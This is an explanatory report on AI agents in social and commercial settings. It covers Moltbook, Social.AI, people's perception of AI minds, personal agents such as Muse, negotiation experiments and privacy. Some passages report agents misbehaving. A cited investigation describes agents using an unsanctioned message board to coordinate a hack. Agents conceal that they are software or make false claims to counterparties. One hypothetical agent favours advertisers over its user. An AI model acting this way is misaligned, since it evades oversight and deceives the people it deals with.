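Hostile talk could still matter if it made agents more willing to deceive their users or evade supervision. The study doesn't test this, and hostile language is a poor guide to which posts are dangerous. Zenity's posts invited agents to cooperate, and attackers disguise malicious skills as useful tools. A filter for anti-human language would miss a friendly guide that leads agents to install malware, while removing a hostile manifesto that contains no instructions.

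Researchers have long studied the codes that artificial agents develop in laboratory games, but on Moltbook, Platformer reports only a proposal for an "agent-only language" and viral posts about private communication that appear to have promoted commercial services. The clearest case of messages between agents leading to harmful action comes from outside Moltbook. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

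## Effects on people who watch agents or socialise among them

Moltbook bars people from posting, but anyone can read it. On Social.AI, an iPhone app from 2024, a person posts to a crowd made up only of agents. People in both settings can also experience the illusion of sociality that Zhang and colleagues found in reply patterns. Moltbook readers may think they are seeing a community even though the accounts barely converse, and Social.AI users may feel popular even though no other people are there.

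### Why a feed of posts looks like a community

Moltbook looks much like Reddit. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* describes a page of posts with upvotes, downvotes and comments, though human visitors can't use the buttons. On Reddit, a high score usually means that many people liked a post, and many comments that people are discussing it. Readers who interpret Moltbook the same way see approval and discussion before reading the posts. Holtz noticed that people excited about the site assumed the agents were interacting socially.

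The posts' first-person language strengthens the impression. In one post, which Scott Alexander included in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an agent calls it "embarrassing" to keep forgetting things and admits to registering a second account after forgetting the first. In another, reproduced in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), an agent tells other agents that they are "debugging your loneliness" while their humans are away. Readers would reasonably take either post as a report of a feeling if a person had written it, but a language model can produce the same words because its training data contains many like them. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told Michigan Public (2026) that models trained on Reddit and science fiction "know how to act like a crazy AI on Reddit".

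Psychologists use the term mind perception for seeing something as able to think, want, feel or suffer. They often divide it into agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes sensing and feeling. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), simple descriptions of an AI system as autonomous or sentient can prompt mind perception. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) compared the two descriptions in experiments with 2,702 people. Describing an AI system as sentient did more to make people see a mind in it and give it moral consideration, while describing it as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening.

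Moltbook's viral posts included a proposal for a private language, which suggests agency, and a complaint about forgetting, which suggests experience. If the experimental results carry over to these posts, the proposal would mostly alarm readers and the complaint would mostly win their sympathy. But He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observable Social Life Spaces* that the effects were small and that participants only read about a hypothetical assistant.

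Screenshots helped preserve this impression because people had little reason to share repetitive posts, such as the same token-minting text. Someone who knew the site only from screenshots would have seen its strangest writing and almost none of this repetition. The community for Crustafarianism, the lobster religion, held only about one in 900 of the posts in Zhang and colleagues' data.

### Moltbook's first week

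Within two days of Moltbook's launch on 28 January, prominent programmers were recommending it. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" of recent times (quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook*). "Takeoff" means a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. He singled out agents discussing how to speak privately. On 30 January, Willison called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet. Elon Musk wrote that this was the very early stages of the singularity, a supposed point at which AI progress outruns human understanding. Musk gave no argument for this, and The Common Reader's *Moltbook* detected amusement in his remark.

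News of Moltbook spread quickly. *Moltbook snapshots of a metaphorical firework* (Making Science Public, 2026) describes how its writer first read about the site in a blog post on 31 January and "saw stuff everywhere" after that. Nautilus lists the claims that people found weird: agents had started a religion, plotted to overthrow humanity, encrypted their conversations and explored the nature of consciousness. Spectators at first thought all of this came from agents talking among themselves, then learned that people were behind at least some of it.

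By 2 February, Karpathy had partly reversed position, calling the site a dumpster fire and warning people not to run the software on their own computers. Karpathy objected to the quality of the posts and the danger to private data, but still thought it unprecedented to have more than 150,000 agents connected in this way. Willison called the content "complete slop" and said the agents were playing out science fiction from their training data, but took the site as evidence that agents had become much more powerful in recent months. Both distinguished between what the agents could do and what their posts seemed to reveal, and screenshots of the posts don't help people make that distinction.

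In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander asked a more useful question after the first weekend: would agents whose religion forbade using tools on the Sabbath stop using them in their ordinary work, stalling their owners' projects one day a week? If not, the religion would exist only as text on a forum.

A cryptocurrency token called MOLT, launched alongside Moltbook, rose by more than 1,800% within 24 hours. The rise accelerated after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on social media. Li describes the rally as resting on "the premise of machine sentience", but a price rise can't show that buyers believed the agents were sentient. Traders may have bought the token only because they expected other people to buy it, and Andreessen's follow gave them good reason to expect that.

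### What anyone has measured

Most accounts of the public reaction are commentary. Quartz concluded that the panic "says more about us" than about the machines. A WBUR commentary (2026) argued that Moltbook shouldn't have surprised anyone, given how many bots already post on Facebook and X. Dhruv Batra, a co-founder of the agent company Yutori, told Fortune (2026) that the reaction was a repeat of 2017, when he was working on a Facebook experiment with negotiating chatbots. The researchers adjusted the bots, which had developed a private language, because they wanted them to negotiate with people. The research continued, but many reports suggested that Facebook had shut it down because the bots had gone rogue.

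These commentators may be right, but they were judging the public from headlines and posts. No researcher seems to have asked people, in a survey or experiment, what they believed about Moltbook. Counting social media posts about the site would measure only attention, because a screenshot shared as a joke counts the same as one shared by someone who believes it. Li claims that the features that led people to see consciousness were concentrated in the most human-influenced posts, but Li's data covers only the agents' posts and their timing, not how readers responded.

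A proper study would need to establish what readers thought about AI minds before they saw Moltbook, because people already differ in how much mind they see in AI. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* cites evidence that a majority may attribute genuine mental states or even consciousness to it. The study would also have to account for automatic reactions, which can differ from stated beliefs. A reader might feel sorry for a forgetful agent and still answer "no" when asked whether it has feelings.

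The closest thing to a measurement is *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 11 people who run agents on the site and a survey of 53, conducted between July and September. All the interviewees were men, most worked in technology, and all had joined at least partly to explore. One hoped his agent would "come up with an original thought". Another paid little attention to what his agent posted, as long as the posts earned karma and weren't flagged as spam.

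In the survey, 63.5% of these owners said they often saw different agents make the same point. Even so, 68% said other agents' reactions had influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal, and 53% said exchanges often advanced their agent's ideas. These answers contrast with the studies that found no lasting influence of one agent on another. The sample may explain some of the difference, because the survey covered only agents whose posts were more distinctive than average, and distinctive agents get more replies. An owner who sees an agent take up another's point in a reply could also easily mistake that for lasting influence.

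Watching agents may also become less rewarding over time. Lai and colleagues measured how varied each agent's posts were within a week and compared them with Reddit users' posts. Agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79, on a scale where two unrelated posts by different Reddit users score about 0.89. The agents' score fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. One owner called a period of identical replies "a complete loss of individuality".

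Some owners asked their agents to describe their relationship. One agent replied that "the shape is his, but the voice is mine". Lai and colleagues caution that such answers reflect how users configured their agents to describe it, which someone who sees only the answer wouldn't know.

### Seeing an agent's social life

He and colleagues tested whether people regard an agent differently when they can watch it among other agents. They gave an agent the persona of a restaurant chef and placed it in a small animated world, where it moved between locations and talked to other agents. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 30 spoke with the chef in two sessions of about 15 minutes on different days. Eight only talked with the chef, another eight also heard it mention events from its simulated life, and the last eight could watch that life on screen as well. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how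 equal the relationship felt.

| Condition | Mean equality rating | Called the agent a partner or friend |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 5.06 | 2 of 8 |
| Agent mentioned its simulated life | 5.75 | 5 of 8 |
| Participants could also watch that life | 6.56 | 6 of 8 |

The ratings rise as the agent's life becomes more visible, but with so few participants this could be chance. When the researchers randomly shuffled participants among the three groups, differences at least this large appeared 12% of the time. An animated world is also more entertaining than a pair of eyes on a five-centimetre screen, so participants may have been responding to the animation.

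The interviews are more informative. One participant said that when the character moves, "your subconscious just assumes it's actually a person", but also described the agent as an electronic pet. Another dismissed its life as a written setting. In the conversation-only group, the number who called the agent a partner or friend rose from two to four after the researchers told them about its world. A description may be enough to change how some people see an agent, or the participants may have been giving the answer the researchers seemed to want.

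People can treat an agent socially outside the laboratory too. In Borges and Gill (2026), *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges describes building an agent called Liv, giving it a picture and phone number, and adding it to group chats with friends. One friend asked Liv why it hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. Borges and Gill conclude that the agent's silence wounded her. That is a lot to infer from a message that could have been teasing, particularly since Borges built the agent. But even if the friend was joking, her message treats Liv as a member of the group who has been rude.

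### Posting to a crowd of agents

*When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what it is like to post among agents. The study examined Social.AI, where a user picks types of follower, such as supporters, haters or pessimists, and receives a burst of replies to each post.

The researchers first collected public comments about the app from Reddit, Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, the App Store and news sites, and kept 883 after cleaning. Two coders sorted them by theme. The largest theme was risk, with 238 comments. In 86 of these, commenters feared that bots would drown out people online, and in 72 they thought the app offered only a false kind of company. One commenter called it great as an art piece but "as a social network it's not social". Brief verdicts were more favourable, with 96 positive and 67 negative. Only 36 comments described the app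 as a source of support. Some commenters were imagining the app rather than describing their own use of it.

For the second part, Yu and colleagues recruited 20 people through a US university and participants' contacts. None had used Social.AI before, and 19 were under 35. Each agreed to use it daily for seven days and keep a diary, for a $10 gift card. The researchers then counted how often each theme came up. Several counts exceed 20, so they refer to mentions rather than participants.

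| Theme in the diaries | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Feeling supported | 24 |
| Useful or thought-provoking replies | 20 |
| Feeling popular | 17 |
| Varied points of view | 14 |
| Replies too alike | 80 |
| Shallow emotional connection | 41 |
| Tiring volume of replies | 13 |
| Social pressure | 7 |
| Guilt or unease about the agents | 7 |

Some participants said they benefited from the agents' replies. One complained to the agents about exam stress and found their replies encouraging. Another, who was thinking about jobs, hadn't considered job satisfaction until the agents raised it. Participants also liked the speed and number of replies, and one wrote, "I feel like a celebrity". Some enjoyed comparing the attitudes of different follower types.

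Complaints about sameness (80) outnumbered all benefits combined (75). The agents' replies arrived all at once and often repeated one another word for word. One participant chose different types of followers for variety but got similar answers, and felt the day's session had been a waste of time. Another missed the debate of a real group and lost the desire to communicate because the agents "only agree with me".

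Participants also saw no real interaction among the agents on Social.AI, and one looked for a main feed and found none. Another, who normally reads social media without posting much, had nothing to read until he posted. Moltbook, by contrast, has a feed that people can browse but not take part in.

Some reactions persisted even though all the participants knew the replies came from software. One participant felt pressured when agents kept asking whether she had followed up on earlier posts. Another felt bad that agents endlessly generated replies for his amusement. On the fifth day, a third participant felt "lonelier than without using" the app. Yu and colleagues explain such reactions with the 1990s theory Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people automatically apply social habits to machines that give social cues. Borges and Gill note that a 2023 replication no longer found this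 effect with desktop computers. They suspect that people now need stronger cues to respond this way, such as an agent's name and its place in a group chat.

The diaries are good evidence of what people liked and disliked, but they can't establish whether Social.AI makes people more or less lonely. The study had no comparison group, and the participants had joined a study rather than seeking out the app for company. Having to use it every day may have caused some of the fatigue. A commenter who said that nobody replied on other networks, and that "these bots feel pretty real", might have reported a very different experience.

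### Loneliness, dependence and human contact

Most research on these effects is about a person talking to one chatbot, which is common. The Social Science Research Council's *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports an Elon University survey which found that 27% of internet-using US adults have social interactions with language models. For the main part of the project, Rainie and Husser polled 1,000 such users in May.

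Yu and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots eased loneliness, and one in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to their closest human friend. Comparing users with non-users can be misleading because people who already feel lonely or poorly supported are more inclined to use chatbots. Loneliness may also change how people perceive AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which people who were told they were likely to end up alone attributed more mind to AI agents. A ten-day diary study cited by He and colleagues found that people with little human support rated an AI more highly, while those with strong support compared it with good human empathy and were less impressed.

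Some evidence of dependence comes from how users react when a companion disappears. Borges and Gill recount that thousands of users mourned GPT-4o's personality when OpenAI retired the model. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) reports that users of the social network RedNote shared chat histories, shutdown notices, export instructions and material for collective action when Chinese companion services were disrupted in July 2026. These cases show that some people become strongly attached to companions, but not how common this is, because people who weren't attached had little reason to post.

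An analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, which He and colleagues summarise, found that the risks of AI companions depend on the role they play. Posts about soulmate companions described emotional support alongside manipulation and distress. Posts about coaches and guardians described practical benefits but also had more signs of behavioural addiction, including disrupted daily life and damage to offline relationships. This is some evidence that chatbots can displace human contact, though it relies on what people chose to write about themselves. Some of the diary keepers on Social.AI said instead that talking to many agents had made them more motivated to see people.

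These findings may not carry over to groups of agents. Attachment to a chatbot seems to depend on a particular personality and a shared history, and a crowd of near-identical followers offers little of either. Social.AI users may therefore be less likely to grieve for an agent. Crowds could be worse in other ways. Agreement from fifty accounts can look like a consensus, and fifty accounts can ask more follow-up questions than one. Groups of agents can also work well when they have a purpose. Yu and colleagues cite a study of chatbots for managing premenstrual syndrome, in which a group produced deeper engagement and more social learning than a single chatbot.

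### Whether simulated company deceives people

Critics of Social.AI argue that the app offers an imitation of something that requires other people. Its defenders reply that users know they are talking to software and can judge for themselves whether it helps. One commenter argued that if people want only support and encouragement, it doesn't matter who provides them.

Social.AI doesn't mislead users about who is replying, as its defenders rightly say. But users who know their followers are agents can still feel popular, or feel guilty for ignoring them. Whether this is deceptive depends on the benefit the agents offer. A restaurant recommendation from an agent is as good as one from a person if the restaurant is good. But being popular means that people like you, and automated replies are no evidence of that.

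Some commenters said the app made them more confident about sharing ideas online, and one thought it would be a perfect first step for people with social anxiety. This kind of practice could help even though nobody is listening, just as rehearsing a speech in an empty room can. But agents that nearly always agree are poor preparation for people who don't, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's confidence carried over to conversations with people.

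Comfort is the hardest case because telling users that they are talking to AI may reduce it. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which people felt less supported when they knew the support came from AI. An app that keeps reminding users that no other people are there would address the concern about deception, but it might also reduce the comfort that lonely users came for.

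## Personal agents that deal with others for their users

A personal agent contacts other people and businesses for its user, so its messages can cost the user money or commit them to something. The agents on Social.AI, by contrast, reply only to their user. OpenClaw made personal agents available to people willing to set up their own software. In September 2026, Meta released one that people can use without technical skill.

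Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September. Meta (2026) says users can give Muse a task in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse can then open a browser, fill out forms, send emails, buy things and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Users can name their agent and choose how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

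*Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports from a call with Meta's executives that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent by 21 October. They may not all use it regularly, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it and that their average purchase is over $200.

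### From a request to a commitment

Delegating a task to an agent involves several steps, and the result can differ from what the user wanted at each one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small example from December 2025, in which agents running on Claude traded Anthropic employees' belongings and one employee, Rowan, got a bike.

The user first states a goal. Rowan's agent had to look for a bike and had $100 to spend. An agent can learn little from a spending limit about what the user wants, since someone who can pay $100 would still rather pay $40.

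The agent then fills in what the user left out. Muse uses what it remembers, and in one of Meta's examples it takes account of friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. The agents in Project Deal relied only on an interview of less than ten minutes. One of them judged its user's taste very well but missed that he didn't need a second snowboard, and it bought him the exact one he already owned.

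When the agent contacts someone, the other side may not know whether it is dealing with software. In *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*, Loosemore (2026) describes asking a friend to have Muse look up British bin collection dates on a site Loosemore had built. The site had an interface made for agents, but Muse used the ordinary web pages and didn't declare that it was an agent.

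Users may wrongly assume that an AI agent is making their phone calls. Meta's Muse can call businesses to book a haircut, check stock or get a quote, and it gives the user a transcript afterwards. Reuters reported on 22 September that contractors had been placing some of these calls, according to *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta had turned on "human agent calls" for half of its employees, who could opt out. Some of them warned that contractors could accidentally receive sensitive information. A Meta spokesperson said the feedback was overwhelmingly positive and promised "proper disclosures" before any public release, but didn't specify who would receive them. The reported trial was among staff, so it doesn't show that people routinely make calls for the public. Facebook's earlier assistant, M, did depend heavily on people. The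 company never automated more than about 30% of M's work and closed it in 2018.

The agent also has to disclose some facts, and it may disclose too much or make things up. Rowan's agent, which had been asked to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, announced in its first post that it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket". Another agent, negotiating a day out with a colleague's dog, blamed a late reply on being busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. The claim was harmless here, but a similar claim in a rental application would be a false statement in the user's name.

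The agent then commits its user to a deal. A colleague's agent asked $75 for a folding bike that needed repair. Rowan's agent countered with $55, and the two agents settled on $65 without consulting either person, because the experiment didn't allow them to.

Muse has more checks. A separate agent, Sentinel, monitors everything that leaves the user's virtual machine, a software-based computer in Meta's cloud where Muse runs. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises the action. Meta says Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed, and that Muse checks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Instinct, a rival assistant, seems to have looser controls. ClawBeat's *Instinct's powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026) reports that Instinct's terms authorise it to enter binding agreements for users, and that testers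 said it sent emails without explicit confirmation. That page is an AI-generated summary of a TechCrunch article, so the details may be less reliable.

Finally, the agent reports back to its user. Muse, for example, shows a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. Even with a complete record, the user can't tell what a different agent would have achieved. Rowan could only find out that the same seller sold the same bike for $38 in another version of the market because Anthropic ran the market four times.

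### Which agents can deal with one another now

Zuckerberg wants to build "a large-scale Muse network as quickly as possible", arguing that billions of Muses could get more done by working together. Yildirim notes that it is unclear what this would involve. The launch version was designed to keep each Muse in its own virtual machine, where other people's agents could not reach it.

Meta's November additions didn't connect users' Muse agents to each other either, so a direct channel between them still appears to be a plan. *Meta makes Muse agents speak* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes voice replies to the user, and *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (Bell, 2026) reports that Instagram will prompt people to use Muse to sort through their saved content.

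Two Muses could already exchange messages by email, though. Isolation keeps one agent out of another's computer, but a Muse with permission to send email can write to an address where another Muse reads the mail. Neither user would necessarily know that software was handling both sides. A dedicated network could at least confirm that each agent represents a real person, if Meta builds in such a check.

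Instinct works in a similar way but has no app. It has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, and users text it, call it or forward emails to it. 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview with founder Noah Shinn on a Chinese business site, puts the company's value at $10 billion and its transactions at over $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel. The service was still invitation-only. The article says that companies are competing to provide an agent that can deal directly with merchants and other agents, but this describes where the industry is heading more than what Instinct does now. The tasks it lists for Instinct include booking hotels, cancelling subscriptions and coordinating meetings, though coordinating a meeting by email could easily put Instinct in touch with someone else's assistant.

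Other companies are entering the same market, including OpenAI with an assistant called Dots and xAI with Grok Bot, according to 投中网's *硅谷最火00后，讲透了AI助理的5个非共识观点* (2026). If people use agents from many companies, a network limited to Muse would cover only some of the exchanges they need.

### Amazon's block

What an agent can do for its user also depends on which businesses accept it. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site within weeks of the launch. Yildirim reports that Amazon was concerned about how Muse handled customers' credentials and account data. Loosemore says Amazon's public reason was that Muse wasn't transparent about being an agent. These concerns are compatible, since a shop that can't distinguish an agent from its customer also can't easily tell who is using the customer's account.

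Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. 虎嗅网 points out that shopping sites' pages and recommendation slots, where Amazon sells advertising, may lose their value once people tell an agent what they want. Better security might therefore not be enough to end the block, even if Amazon's security concerns are sincere.

A group of large banks has proposed that everyone involved in a transaction should know when an AI agent is helping to make it and who the agent is acting for. This would address the complaint about transparency, but it would also make agents easier to refuse, which may be one reason a developer would hesitate to adopt the proposal. For users, the immediate problem is that an agent asked to find the cheapest option may be unable to check one of the largest shops.

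### What revealing a limit can cost

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a used phone and the seller would accept as little as 60. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and their gains total 40. If they split this evenly, the price is 80 and each gains 20.

If the buyer's agent reveals the limit of 100, the seller's agent can hold out for that amount. At that price, the buyer gains nothing from the deal and pays 20 more than under the even split. Likewise, if the seller's agent reveals that it would accept 60, the buyer's agent can hold out for 60, which would leave the seller with no gain and 20 less than under the even split.

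The buyer may lose less than the full 20, because a seller who holds out for 100 risks losing the sale, and a buyer who can find the same phone elsewhere doesn't have to accept. Rowan's agent revealed its limit of $100 and still paid only $65, although it might have paid less by keeping the limit secret. Bluffing is also risky. If the buyer's agent insists that it can't pay more than 55, the seller will refuse, and the buyer will lose the 20 that an even split would have given.

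### Bargaining over real products

An agent might give away some of its user's advantage even without stating the user's limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over products such as cars, electronics and homes, using real retail prices. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself. They bargained over 50 products at five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Each negotiation lasted up to 30 rounds.

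Buyers' agents with high budgets settled more readily, even though their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. Agents with lower budgets got much larger discounts on the same products. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an agent with a budget equal to the wholesale cost needs a large discount to stay within it. Still, users might do better by giving the agent a limit below their real one and raising it if no seller agrees.

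The models also differed greatly in bargaining ability. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's model did. Changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. So a shopper who pays for a better agent may gain less than a shop that does the same. However, the 2.6 points could understate the value of a good buyer's agent, because GPT-3.5 may have given every buyer a large discount.

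Hard bargaining also has a drawback, as o3 completed fewer deals than average at every budget. Someone who urgently needs a car may be better off with an agent that concedes a little.

Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents accepted less than the wholesale cost. Others kept negotiating without reaching a deal. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably make fewer such mistakes. Even so, the gap between stronger and weaker agents could persist, because it depends on how the two sides' agents compare.

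### Whether people notice a weaker agent

Project Deal was more realistic because it involved real people and goods. Sixty-nine employees each got a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know about the difference. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to actual exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

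The table shows how having Opus instead of Haiku changed a person's results. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
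| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 37.8% |

The average price was about $20, so people with the weaker agent lost roughly an eighth of the price on a typical deal. Haiku buyers who faced Opus sellers paid $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both agents used Opus. That gap is larger than the $2.45 in the table, but it comes from sales of different items. The table's estimates come from sales of the same item, so they are a better guide to the model's effect.

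People with Haiku didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

This evidence is suggestive, but with only 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret because the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If the two parties were the buyer and the seller, complaints from Haiku's buyers and Haiku's sellers would cancel out.

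But real users would probably notice even less. The participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them. Someone with a single agent sees only one price, which may look reasonable.

### A simulated market with many sellers

Bargaining skill matters less if the agent approaches the wrong sellers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer's agent searches for businesses, messages some of them, receives offers and pays for one. The customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. An order that lacks any requirement is worth nothing to the customer. The score for each purchase is:

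customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items, so if the dish costs $11 on average, its value is $22. Buying it for $10 at a suitable restaurant yields a gain of $12, while buying it for $9 at one without the required live music yields a loss of $9.

When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly reached the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. The commercial models still did better than choosing at random among businesses with the right menu items, or choosing the cheapest of those businesses without checking amenities. No people took part, so the comparison doesn't show that agents do better than people.

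Customers' total gain fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Every model was also strongly biased towards the first offer it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

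An agent that accepts the first offer gives up much of the benefit of asking many sellers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the harm from extra choice may come partly from how they designed the market. A marketplace could, for example, hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, so that replying first would bring no advantage.

### Whose interests the agent serves

All these experiments assume that an agent at least tries to get its user a good deal. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, sees a possible conflict of interest in Muse, because a personal agent that works well ends up mediating everything its user buys. Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, who would pay a lot to influence those purchases.

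An agent could favour an advertiser without saying anything false. For example, it could include the advertiser's hotel in a shortlist of three and leave out a cheaper one. The user would see a reasonable choice within the budget and approve it.

A network of Muses could create a second conflict, because Meta's software might represent both sides. In the phone example, it would have the buyer's limit of 100 and the seller's limit of 60. It could set the price at 80 to split the gain evenly, which the two sides could not arrange themselves without trusting each other. But it could also set the price at 95 to favor a seller that advertises on Facebook, and the buyer would see only that the price was below 100. There is no evidence that Meta does this or plans to.

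Meta replies that Muse doesn't share conversations or the data in a person's virtual machine with Meta's advertising systems, and that the product contains no advertising. In *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, Constantin (2026) calls the promise not to share data "a policy rather than a property of the system", since the technical design doesn't yet stop Meta from seeing the data. Meta said that later in 2026 it would introduce a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds.

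Encryption would make the promise much stronger, but it protects only the information that passes from Muse to Meta. Meta's business relationships could still affect what Muse recommends. A ban on advertisements inside Muse helps, but it may still allow commissions or preferred partners. Muse also uses posts that people save on Instagram, where Meta's ranking and advertising influence what they see.

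Meta will probably face pressure to make money from the agent. Zuckerberg called Muse "very compute intensive to run", and Meta isn't charging everyone at the start because it wants the network to grow. Most of what people need is free, and those who want more can subscribe for $20 or $100 a month.

Shinn argues that agents funded by advertising would manipulate their users. Instinct instead plans to be free for users and take a commission from merchants, as Apple Pay and American Express do. Shinn says this aligns the company's interests with the user's, but it does so only partly. With a 3% commission, for instance, Instinct would earn $12 on a $400 hotel booking, $9 on a $300 one, and nothing from a hotel that refused to pay. Charging users directly reduces this problem but excludes people who can't afford the fee.

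### What users stand to gain

The simplest argument for personal agents is that they take over tedious work. Many people never get around to cancelling a subscription or asking for a lower bill, and an agent can do both for them. Shinn expects companies that profit from customers' inertia to suffer. In Project Deal, 46% of the people asked said they would pay for an agent like theirs. The respondents were volunteers from an AI company who had each received $100, so the figure for the general public could be much lower.

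Agents could also help people who bargain badly. One participant in Project Deal asked for an agent that would be nice to colleagues, while another wanted one that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or, after allowing for asking prices, on what people received or paid. A shy person may therefore do as well as a confident one if both have the same model. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between this finding and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's characteristics and prompts do affect how their agents perform. Neither Project Deal nor the simulations compared an agent's deal with what its user would have got alone, the comparison that matters most to someone who hates haggling.

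Zhu and colleagues warn that people with access to stronger models could get better deals, which would add to economic inequality. Even so, someone with a mediocre agent may be better off than before if they used to pay the asking price every time.

Agents can make it easier for people and businesses to find out what the other wants. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a business that doesn't list every version of its product online, so customers have to phone to ask. Most customers wouldn't phone twenty businesses, but an agent can question all twenty with little effort from its user. If the businesses have agents too, answering also takes little effort. If they don't, the enquiries take up staff time, and nineteen of the twenty lead to no sale.

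## What personal agents reveal about users and other people

A personal agent can reveal more than a buyer's spending limit. To run errands for its user, it may read their messages, contacts, calendar and payments, much of which comes from or describes other people. It can also infer things the user never stated. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) describes early testing in which Muse used an Amazon shipping address to work out where a user's family lived.

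An agent's use of private information poses less risk while only the user reads what it writes. Once the agent writes to a restaurant, a buyer or another person's agent, it may tell one recipient something that was only appropriate to share with another. A receiving agent may also store the text and pass it to its own user. Meta's planned network of Muses would make such exchanges routine. Such a leak is also harder to repair than the API key leaks on Moltbook, because a user can't replace an exposed medical history the way an owner can replace a key.

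### What each recipient should learn

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A fact can therefore remain private even when several people know it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to describe a symptom to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

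Suppose Anna asks her agent to arrange a dinner for six. One guest, Ben, has told her in a message that he is having chemotherapy and must avoid raw fish. The agent needs this information to choose a restaurant, but what it should share depends on who it is talking to.

| Recipient | What the recipient needs | What the agent should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | One guest can't eat raw fish | Ben's name and illness |
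| Other guests | The time and place | Why the agent chose that restaurant |
| Ben | The menu has dishes he can eat | Anything the other guests told Anna in confidence |

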